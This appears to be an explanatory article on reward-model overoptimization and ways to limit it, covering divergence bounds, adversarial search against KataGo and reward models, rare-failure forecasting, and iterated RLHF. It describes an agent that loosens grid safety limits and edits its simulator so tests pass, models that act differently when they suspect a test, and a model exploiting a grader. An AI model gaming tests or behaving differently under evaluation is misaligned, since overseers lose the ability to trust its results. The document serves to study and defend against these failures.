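The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. An output with a probability of 10⁻¹² almost certainly won't appear among a million samples, and reinforcement learning can't reward an output it never samples. Kwa and colleagues also note that putting an upper limit on the reward rules out the problem. But capping a reward can create a new error when large values are real. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

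### Tests for heavy tails in reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They first scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. The smaller model's scores closely followed a bell curve, while the result for Starling was ambiguous. They then used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic base policy than random tokens. Those scores were also close to a bell curve.

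Samples of this size can't reveal a one-in-a-trillion output, so the researchers also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The highest-scoring sequence found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary outputs, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. In the heavy-tailed case, by contrast, a large gain requires almost no KL divergence.

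These tests are consistent with light tails but can't prove them, because the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The tests also measured the tail of the reward, not of the error, although a light-tailed reward with a heavy-tailed error would be unusual.

Light tails alone don't make KL divergence a safe limit either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit. The independence assumption is doubtful. In one of their counterexamples, the true value follows a bell curve, as does the proxy's error on mediocre outputs, but the proxy makes no errors on very good or very bad ones. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores then favors mediocre outputs whose errors raise their scores, and the average true value falls back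 to that of a random output. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall.

### What a chi-squared limit guarantees

KL divergence is weak here because it uses a logarithm. Let w(y) be the factor by which optimization multiplies an output's probability. In the worked example, w is a billion for the outputs with huge errors, but its logarithm is only about 21. The chi-squared divergence (χ²) uses w itself:

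χ² = E_D[(w − 1)²]

where D is now the base policy. This also equals the average of w over the optimized policy's outputs, minus 1. The table compares the two divergences with the largest value of w, which a quantilizer caps at 1/q.

| Measure of distance | How it uses w | Value in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Averages log w | 0.02 |
| χ² divergence | Averages w, then subtracts 1 | 1,000,000 |
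| Quantilizer's cap | Takes the largest w | 1,000,000,000 |

A limit on χ² also limits how far the mean error can move. Let e be the error, with mean μ and standard deviation σ under the base policy, and let P be the optimized policy. Then

E_P[e] − E_D[e] = E_D[(w − 1)·e] = E_D[(w − 1)(e − μ)] ≤ √E_D[(w − 1)²] · √E_D[(e − μ)²] = σ√χ²

The first step turns an average over P into a weighted average over D. Subtracting μ changes nothing because w − 1 averages to zero. The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two factors' root-mean-square sizes.

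For the error with the t⁻³ tail, the standard deviation σ is 0.87, so a χ² budget of 1 limits the rise in mean error to at most 0.87. The developer needs to know only the standard deviation of the error on the base policy's outputs, and can estimate it from a labeled sample. But if the tail is t⁻² or heavier, the standard deviation is infinite and the bound is useless.

The bound is also very conservative. When outputs rarely repeat, best-of-n has a χ² of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or about n/2, so the permitted error grows with the square root of n. In the Gaussian example, where σ is 1, the bound for best-of-1,000 allows the mean error to rise by 22, but the actual rise is 2.3. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that the worst case can be that bad by constructing a problem in which the loss from best-of-n grows at least in proportion to √n times the reward model's root-mean-square error,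 until it levels off. A developer who can't tell whether the error is Gaussian or the worst case has to accept a much tighter limit than the Gaussian case needs.

### Chi-squared limits in training

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the same inequality to bound the true reward. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r on the base policy's behavior. With both rewards measured in their own standard deviations, the proxy is then r times the true reward plus a remainder with standard deviation √(1 − r²). A limit on χ² also limits how much the remainder can contribute, which gives

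true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

For r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. As optimization continues, √χ² usually grows faster than the proxy gain, until no true gain is guaranteed. In the Gaussian example, the guaranteed gain at n = 10 is 0.11, while the true gain is 1.1. At n = 100 no gain is guaranteed, although the true gain is 1.8.

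Laidlaw and colleagues limit the change in a policy's occupancy measure, which covers the states it reaches as well as the actions it takes. The usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning compares two policies' actions in each state, so it can miss small changes that add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy by the KL measure while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The divergence between occupancy measures is hard to calculate directly, so they train a second network to tell the two policies' behavior apart and estimate the divergence from its output. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two kinds of limit are equivalent.

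The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with higher numbers better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Limit | Traffic control | Pandemic policy | Glucose control | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
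| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |

Any of these limits was far better than none. For glucose, switching from actions to occupancy mattered much more than switching from KL to χ². For the chatbot, χ² beat KL by only 0.13, less than the standard deviation of the KL results across runs (0.27). In the pandemic task, the best result (−10.24) came from a KL limit on states alone. The researchers used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength for each method. A developer without access to the true reward might choose a worse one, though most of the χ² and occupancy limits worked over a wider range of strengths.

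In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) apply a χ² limit to DPO, the method that trains a policy directly on preference pairs. DPO measures how far the policy has moved on an answer by log w, where w is the factor by which the answer's probability has changed. Their version, χPO, uses w + log w, and the added w dominates when w is large. With rewards between 0 and R and a penalty of strength β, the ideal policy under a KL penalty can raise an answer's probability by a factor of about exp(R/β), while χPO's ideal policy can raise it only by a factor of about 1 + R/β. At R/β = 10, these factors are about 22,000 and 11.

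Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's policy is nearly as good as any policy that the preference data cover well. The number of comparisons needed grows with the average of w over the well-covered policy's answers. For DPO, the number can grow with how poorly the data cover the worst-covered policy that DPO might learn, even when a good policy is well covered. They conclude that some overoptimization comes from the training method rather than a lack of data. The proof assumes that preferences follow a standard formula and that the model can represent the ideal policy. Its error bound also includes a factor of exp(2R), which is already about 22,000 at R = 5, and the best β depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know.

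### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, unlimited optimization of almost any proxy that scores only the outcome of an agent's actions leads to disaster. Where those conditions hold, limiting optimization is more than a precaution.

Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. A robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. A result counts as catastrophic if its expected value falls below a threshold between the two. In one of their examples, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages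 are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so the tests still pass. These changes improve the proxy reward but raise the risk of a serious blackout.

The proof counts how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain. To keep the expected value above a threshold V, it needs at least

(1/p) · KL(V‖v) bits

Here v is the average value from optimizing the best reward chosen without any information, plus half the standard deviation of that value. KL(V‖v) is the divergence, in bits, between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. Finally, p is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most achievable outcome.

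The factor 1/p arises because the designer fixes the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes are achievable. Suppose outcomes fall at random into a billion groups, and only one group will be achievable. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest proxy score in that group. The proxy therefore has to score a good outcome highest in a large share of the billion groups, and specifying each of these outcomes takes information. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

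The bound can be much smaller than this suggests. Suppose one outcome in a million has a value of 1, the rest have 0, and the threshold is 0.5. Then v is about 0.0005 and the divergence is 4.5 bits. Even if p is one in a billion, the bound is 4.5 billion bits, or about 560 megabytes, which is less than the amount of text developers already use to train language models. An outcome may take terabytes to describe in full, but the bound depends only on the information needed to pick out an acceptable one. For that information to reach terabytes, the share of acceptable outcomes would need trillions of zeros after the decimal point.

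The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about other blackouts. A second version lets similar outcomes share a value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that 1/p could remain just as large. They assume that either all the outcomes in a group of similar ones are achievable or none are. But a broad group, such as all futures in which the power stays on and nobody gets hurt, probably contains at least one achievable outcome. If p is one half for such groups, the bound in the example falls to 9 bits.

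The proof also assumes that people's values are unrelated to which outcomes are achievable. This is doubtful, since people have built much of the world to make the outcomes they like easier to reach. The proof covers only proxies that stay fixed while the agent learns about its environment, and Marklund and colleagues themselves suggest updating the proxy as a remedy.

They also argue that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount both averts catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. Their theorem shows only that, however little information the designer can provide, some proxy and some strength of KL penalty will make the agent do better than the best uninformed policy, provided that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in value. The improvement could be tiny, so the theorem doesn't show that the right limit keeps most of the value optimization could offer. It also doesn't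 specify how strong the penalty should be, so a developer would again need gold scores to set it.

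## The view that the boundary has to be found by searching for failures

Limiting optimization reduces the damage from errors that nobody has found. Some researchers argue that developers should search for those errors deliberately, because random testing is a poor way to find them. A random test draws typical inputs, while an optimizer, or a person trying to misuse the model, looks for the inputs that best serve their goal. Random testing will therefore probably miss a failure that is rare but easy to reach on purpose, even though an optimizer will probably find it.

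### What a clean test shows

If a model passes 3,000 random trials without a failure, its developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, because a model that failed at that rate would pass all 3,000 only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In general, n trials without a failure rule out rates above about 3/n at the same confidence level, so ruling out rates above one in a million takes about three million trials.

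That bound may be good enough for ordinary use, but it offers little protection against an optimizer. A trick that appears in one output in 10,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing in the 3,000 trials, yet best-of-10,000 sampling would usually return it if it earned the top proxy score. The bound also covers only the kinds of input the trials sampled.

### What an adversarial search optimizes

An adversarial search tries inputs from an allowed set, scores how badly the model does on each, and looks for the worst result. It can follow the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the score, or use a second model trained to propose inputs. People can also search by hand.

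One confirmed failure proves that the model can fail, but not that the failure matters in practice. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that optimization can turn up failures too rare to occur in use. The token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found by search is also too improbable to occur in use.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because how much it tells the tester depends on how good the search was. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious flaw. If the search would catch such a flaw 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers that probability to 17%. If it would catch the flaw only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 44%. Testers rarely know how likely their search is to catch a flaw. They can plant flaws and count how many the search finds, but natural flaws may be harder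 to find.

### A superhuman Go program that loses to weak players

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search explores how the game might continue. Search is measured in visits per move, and more visits make the program stronger.

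Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When planning a move, it could query KataGo's network to predict the reply, but it had no access to the network's weights. It played older versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones as it began to win.

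The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules KataGo was trained to use. Under the rules most people play by, KataGo would have won many of those games, because players normally remove hopeless stones before counting.

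The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and repeated the attack. The new adversary exploited a more serious flaw. It led KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones without detecting, until too late, that the whole group was about to be captured. It won all 1,048 games when the patched program played without search, and 95.7% of games when the program used 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human at that setting. Against the unpatched program, the adversary won 72% of games even at ten million visits.

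Both adversaries beat KataGo by steering it into positions that it misjudges. They are not better at Go than KataGo, since both lose to amateur players. KataGo's training had rarely required it to judge these positions correctly, because its usual opponent was a copy of itself. The second attack also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without computer help.

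What the search found depended heavily on how much compute it used. The second adversary used up to 14% of KataGo's training compute, roughly 100 times as much as the first. A tester with only 20 GPU-days could have found the passing flaw, patched it, found nothing in the next search, and concluded that KataGo was reliable.

### Repairs that moved the failure

Such a flaw should be easy to fix in Go. There are few legal moves, the program is already far better than any human, and people can easily learn to avoid the ring-shaped trap. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses by training new adversaries against each one.

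KataGo's developer had already tried one of these defenses. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games began from positions like those in the attack. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. But after Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further against the defended program, it won 92% of its games. This further training used 8% of the compute that had gone into the defense. A separate adversary exposed a new kind of mistake, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then can't legally recapture. The developer added examples of both attacks to the training data, but another adversary still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo playing with 65,536 visits.

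For the next defense, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The final version lost only a few percent of its games against adversaries it had trained against, but it did much worse against adversaries it had not seen.

| Version of KataGo | New adversary's win rate | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's compute, as a share of KataGo's |
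|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defense | 97% | 4,096 | Under 14% |
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | 91% | 512 | 6% |
| After nine rounds, final adversary | 42% | 65,536 | 26% |
| After nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 | Under 5% |

The remaining defense replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The new program played at a professional level but lost to the same kind of ring-shaped attack. The network type is therefore probably not the cause of the weakness, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead.

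The repairs had some effect. The program trained for nine rounds was harder to attack when it searched more, and some adversaries that beat it at low search settings did poorly at high ones. Still, KataGo had learned to recognize particular versions of the trap without learning the general idea, which human players pick up quickly. A developer who tested only against the old adversaries would have greatly overestimated how much the repairs had helped.

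These attacks required unlimited practice against a fixed copy of the program. An attacker who can make only a few queries, or whose target changes every week, would have a harder task. But an optimizer training against a fixed reward model has the same kind of access as the Go adversaries.

### Searching for a reward model's errors

The rules of Go determine who won a game, but no equivalent rules determine whether an answer deserves the score a reward model gives it. A search that finds a high-scoring answer therefore still has to establish that the answer is bad. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) does this with a second reward model instead of human labels.

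They train an adversarial policy by reinforcement learning to write answers that maximize

R₁(x, y) − λ·R₂(x, y)

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, R₁ is the score from the reward model under test, and R₂ is the score from the second model. The two scores are on a common scale. An answer counts only if R₁ exceeds the average score of ordinary answers to the same prompt. The researchers set λ between 8 and 12, so the search mainly looks for answers that the second model considers terrible and the tested model still considers above average. Giving the two models equal weight cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%, presumably because the search then found many answers that both models liked to different degrees.

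The method keeps an answer as an error if the gap between the models is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average gap for ordinary answers. It then pairs the error with an ordinary answer that scored well and labels the ordinary answer as better, which produces a new training example without human judgment.

The labels are right only if the second model is right that the answer is bad. To check this, Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models and had people compare 50 pairs of answers for each. People agreed that the adversarial answer was worse in 100% of pairs for the 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for the 70-billion-parameter model and 79% for the 340-billion-parameter model. So they did not confirm about a fifth of the supposed errors in the two larger models. Each model had different weaknesses, and attacks on one mostly failed on the others.

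The directed search also found far more errors than ordinary overoptimization did. In an experiment with a gold reward model, the researchers trained a policy against the proxy for three times the optimal duration. Its answer scored above average on the proxy and very low on the gold model for only 1.3% of test prompts. The adversarial policy produced such answers for all 128 test prompts.

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the new pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one. Their best gold score was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that training stayed safe for longer. Average accuracy on a standard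 benchmark rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, which would not have revealed this benefit.

The attack's failure after two rounds is weak evidence on its own, since KataGo also learned to beat every adversary it had trained against. The longer stable training is more convincing because it was a separate search with a different objective. But the method can't find an error that both reward models make, since it never counts a bad answer as an error if both rate it highly. It also tripled the computation, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the adversarial answers were too similar.

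### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A search can show that a failure exists without showing how common it is. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) try to estimate the probability of a failure that would almost never appear in a random sample of practical size.

One of their approaches is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a new distribution q that makes the failure more common, then corrects for the change. If p(x) is an input's original probability, then

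P(failure) = average over x from q of [ p(x)/q(x) if the model fails on x, and 0 otherwise ]

Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a billion, and the new distribution makes every failing input 100 million times as likely. About 100 of 1,000 samples will then be failures. Each failure is given a weight of 10⁻⁸ to correct for the oversampling, so the estimated failure probability is 100 × 10⁻⁸ / 1,000, or one in a billion. Any search method that finds failures can be used for this estimate, provided the tester can calculate each sample's probability under both the original and the new distribution.

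Wu and Hilton's other approach can work without any failing inputs. They record the model's internal activations on random inputs, fit a distribution to them, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the failure. In the best version, they split each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treat the parts as independent. They can then combine any first part with any second part, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

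They tested both approaches on language models with one, two and four layers. A "failure" occurred when a particular token was the model's top choice for the next token, which had a true probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these probabilities by running 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs. Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

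Importance sampling doesn't work when no search can find a failure. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function for which nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate, because all outputs are about equally likely. A method based on activations could in principle handle such cases.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling often returns an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. They also object that the earlier comparison adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. Their own method moves through activation space in stages, so a one-in-a-billion event might be split into nine successive steps, each with a probability of one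 in ten. It was more accurate than Wu and Hilton's activation method on two of the three models and about equal on the third. But the older method could score better when the comparison penalized underestimates heavily, because it tends to overestimate. A developer may prefer that bias when estimating the risk of a catastrophic failure.

These experiments involved much simpler failures than the ones developers worry about most. The models were tiny, the inputs were independently drawn tokens, and each failure was a single token. A harmful plan that unfolds over hundreds of steps has no comparably simple definition.

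### Forecasting a large deployment from a small test

Jones and colleagues study full-sized chatbots and ask how bad the worst of 100,000 queries will be if none of 1,000 test queries produces a harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues' method relies on the fact that a chatbot's answers to the same query vary. A query that the model almost always refuses may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They call the probability of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, p. Measuring p for each query gives much more information than recording only whether a single answer was harmful.

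The forecast uses extreme-value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave as the sample grows. Each query gets a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p. For the highest scores, the theory suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line, aψ + b, where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in n exceeds, Q(n), then satisfies

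log(1/n) = a·Q(n) + b, so Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Converting this score back to a probability, p(n), gives

−log p(n) = C·n^(1/a), where C = exp(b/a)

Because a is negative, the right-hand side shrinks as n grows, and each tenfold increase in n shrinks it by the same factor. Suppose the fitted probability is one in a million for the worst of 100 queries and one in 100,000 for the worst of 1,000. Written as one in a power of ten, the exponent has fallen from 6 to 5, so each tenfold increase multiplies it by 5/6. At 10,000 queries the exponent is 4.17, which gives a probability of about one in 15,000, and at 100,000 queries it is 3.47, or about one in 3,000.

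Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, used samples of 100 to 1,000 of them to make forecasts, and checked the forecasts against the rest. Their method fits a line to the top ten scores, and for comparison they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The table shows the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

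| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability of any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a given elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

These forecasts are rough, since an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. For the highest elicitation probability, 72% were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have been off by a factor of many thousands. The bell curve underestimated the risk 72% of the time, and the line 34%. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and looked for dangerous content, the average error was only 0.17.

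The last row of the table matters because many small risks can add up. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-50,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 86%.

The main limitation is that the test and deployment queries came from the same source. The forecast covers a user who tries n queries of a known kind and keeps the best result, much like best-of-n, but not an attacker who learns from each attempt, as the Go adversaries did. Jones and colleagues also checked forecasts only for deployments with at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, while a popular chatbot may receive millions of times as many.

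### Models that suspect a test

Models do not always behave the same way in tests as in use, though these methods all assume they do. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) notes that models often write that they seem to be in a test, guess at its purpose, and occasionally change their behavior in response. Adversarial search may make this worse, because the inputs it produces often look unnatural. Developers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

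Models that suspect they are being tested do not always behave differently. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it a purpose for the test did make a difference, and the right purpose and a wrong one changed the success rate in opposite directions.

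*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post by peralice (2026), reports a small experiment that fits this explanation. Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. From that line, the model could learn both that it was being tested and roughly what the test measured. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. On a separate coding task that was not designed as a trap, Fable 5.2 did exploit a weakness in the grader. peralice describes the results as very tentative, and the work took only a couple of days.

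A developer who tests for cheating with traps the model can recognize could therefore get a reassuring result from a model that still cheats elsewhere. Tests can also overstate how often a model fails. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that some test failures happen because the model misreads the purpose of the test, and these failures may be much rarer in real use.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines adversarial auditing with fixed tests and with monitoring during training and deployment, and describes where each falls short. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their forecasts to live traffic, so that developers can track the highest elicitation probability as it rises and estimate how much longer a deployment can safely continue. Since the queries would come from real users, they would also be less likely to look like a test.

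## The view that the boundary should be re-measured as optimization proceeds

A search for failures tests one version of a model. Further training changes the model's outputs, so a boundary measured beforehand may no longer apply. Some researchers therefore optimize a little, measure again around the current outputs, and use the result to decide how far to optimize next.

In engineering, an optimizer can re-measure the boundary as it proceeds without ever crossing it, if certain assumptions hold. Developers of language models can't meet those assumptions, so they usually let the policy cross the boundary during training and then use new data to correct the reward model.

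### An optimizer that estimates its own safe region

Bayesian optimization looks for the best setting of a system when each test is slow or expensive. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next test. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced a version called SafeOpt, which tries to avoid any test whose true performance is below a safety threshold h. One application was choosing electrode settings for rats with spinal cord injuries, where bad settings are often painful.

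SafeOpt needs at least one setting that the user already knows is safe. It also needs a slope limit L, which means that the performance of two settings a distance d apart differs by at most L·d. It then repeats four steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. This model gives each setting a predicted performance and an uncertainty, which is usually smaller near settings that SafeOpt has already tested.
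2. Use these to calculate a confidence interval for each setting's true performance.
3. Certify a new setting x′ as safe if some certified setting x satisfies l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where l(x) is the bottom of the interval for x. The new setting is then safe even if x is as bad as its interval allows and performance falls from there as steeply as possible.
4. Consider the certified settings that might be the best, along with those that might lead to new certified settings. Test the one with the widest interval.

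A variant also certifies a setting when the bottom of its own interval is at or above h.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simpler rule that makes the arithmetic easier to follow. It replaces the bottom of the interval with the measured result minus the largest possible measurement error. Suppose a machine has one dial, its performance must stay at or above 2, performance changes by at most 1 per unit of the dial, and measurements are off by at most 0.5. The operator knows that setting 3 is safe and always tests the highest certified setting next.

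| Setting tested | Measured performance | Lowest possible performance | Certified settings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 4 | 1 to 5 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 5 | 1 to 8 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 3 | 1 to 9 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 to 9 |

After the first test, performance at setting 3 is at least 4, so it can't fall below 2 within two units. The last test leaves no margin, so the expansion stops. Testing setting 9 again might give a higher reading and certify a little more, but no series of tests can certify settings beyond the point where true performance drops below 2. If performance dips to 1 at setting 11 and climbs to 8 at setting 20, the operator will never find the better setting.

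The slope limit also has to be right. If performance could really change by 3 per unit, it could have been as low as −2 at setting 5, and the second test might have damaged the machine.

### What SafeOpt guarantees

Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, every setting SafeOpt tests is safe. With the same probability, it also finds, after enough tests, a setting nearly as good as the best one any method could safely reach from the same start. In their experiments on recorded data, an optimizer without the safety rule soon chose unsafe settings, while SafeOpt rarely did.

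The proof assumes a safe start, a correct slope limit, bounded noise and valid confidence intervals. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) warns that a safe but poor start can leave a cautious search stuck nearby. Valid intervals are harder to ensure, because their width depends on an upper limit on the function's norm, a measure of how large and rough the function is.

Fiedler and colleagues tested what happens when the intervals are wrong by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function. With valid intervals, no run tested an unsafe setting. Most practical versions of SafeOpt set the interval width to a fixed multiple of the uncertainty instead of using the proper formula. When that multiple was 2, a common choice, 2,862 runs tested an unsafe setting, and 1,338 did when the proper formula was used with too low a limit on the norm.

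They also found no way to derive the limit on the norm from ordinary engineering knowledge, and setting it very high can stop the search from expanding. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proposes estimating the norm from data, with a proof of safety. The rule in the dial example doesn't need the norm, only limits on slope and noise, which an engineer may know from physics or simulation.

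### Refreshing the reward model

The counterpart for language models is iterated RLHF. Developers sample pairs of outputs from the current policy, have people compare them, retrain the reward model on the comparisons, optimize the policy again, and repeat. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used this loop in 2022, after finding that their reward models were poorly calibrated at high scores, where they had little data. (Developers can refit probes to a changing policy in the same way.)

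Unlike SafeOpt, this loop has no certified region. The policy may produce bad outputs, and the raters discover them afterwards. That is acceptable if the outputs reach only raters, but not if they reach users or control equipment.

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit. Suppose the policy travels a total distance d in k equal rounds, and each fresh reward model starts a new curve with the same α and β. The gold score is then

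k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Refreshing the reward model over k rounds adds βd log k to the predicted score, where d is the distance from the base policy and β is a fitted coefficient. Under this formula, the peak lies k times as far from the base policy, and the score there is k times as high. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

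In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF, each adding 1,000 comparisons, with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The best method trained the reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarted the policy from its original state each round. Beyond about 200 nats, the first round's gold score turned negative, while the fourth round's stayed positive.

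The score also stayed positive when the reward model was trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, so the improvement came partly from where the data were collected, not just from the amount. But 1,000 comparisons is a very small dataset, and a fixed reward model with more data might have stayed reliable for longer. Gains mostly leveled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

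Gao and colleagues' formula assumes that each round continues from the previous policy. When Wolf and colleagues trained this way, the policy overoptimized early and did not recover, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. A better reward model may therefore fail to repair a policy that has already overoptimized.

### Fixed and refreshed rewards compared

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared fixed and refreshed reward models on mathematics problems. Their reward model scores an answer by comparing it with a reference solution. They updated the refreshed model at every training step using pairs of right and wrong answers. Each right answer came from the current policy, and a program confirmed that it matched the reference. A language model then rewrote it to produce the wrong answer.

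In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied writing and roleplay, where no program can check the answer. Every five training steps, a language model examined recent outputs and their scores, diagnosed faults in the scoring system, and proposed revisions. The method compared the revisions on the same outputs and adopted one only if it fixed the fault without spoiling scores that were already useful.

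| Experiment | Before training | Fixed reward | Refreshed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, mathematics (Llama-3.2-1B) | 38.5 | 24.8 | 42.7 |
| Li and colleagues, roleplay (Qwen3-4B) | 60.9 | 59.9–60.0 | 65.7 |
| Li and colleagues, writing (Qwen3-4B) | 54.9 | 56.3–56.5 | 57.0 |

In mathematics, training against the fixed reward model left the policy much worse than it was before training. Updating the reward model prevented this, even though its accuracy on a standard benchmark stayed near 89.7%. The updates probably corrected errors on the outputs the policy was producing at the time, which a fixed benchmark would largely miss.

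However, these updates relied on a program that could recognize right answers. Using that program directly as the reward gave an average of 42.2, only half a point less than the refreshed reward model did. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on a fixed reward model, but weaker evidence that refreshing it would work where no such program exists.

Li and colleagues' experiment addresses that harder case. They also started a new run with the final scoring system from their roleplay run and kept it fixed throughout. The new policy scored only 60.6, so the benefit came from revising the system during training, not just from ending up with a better system. Two other methods that revised their scoring criteria during training did no better on roleplay than methods with fixed criteria, so how developers revise the reward also matters.

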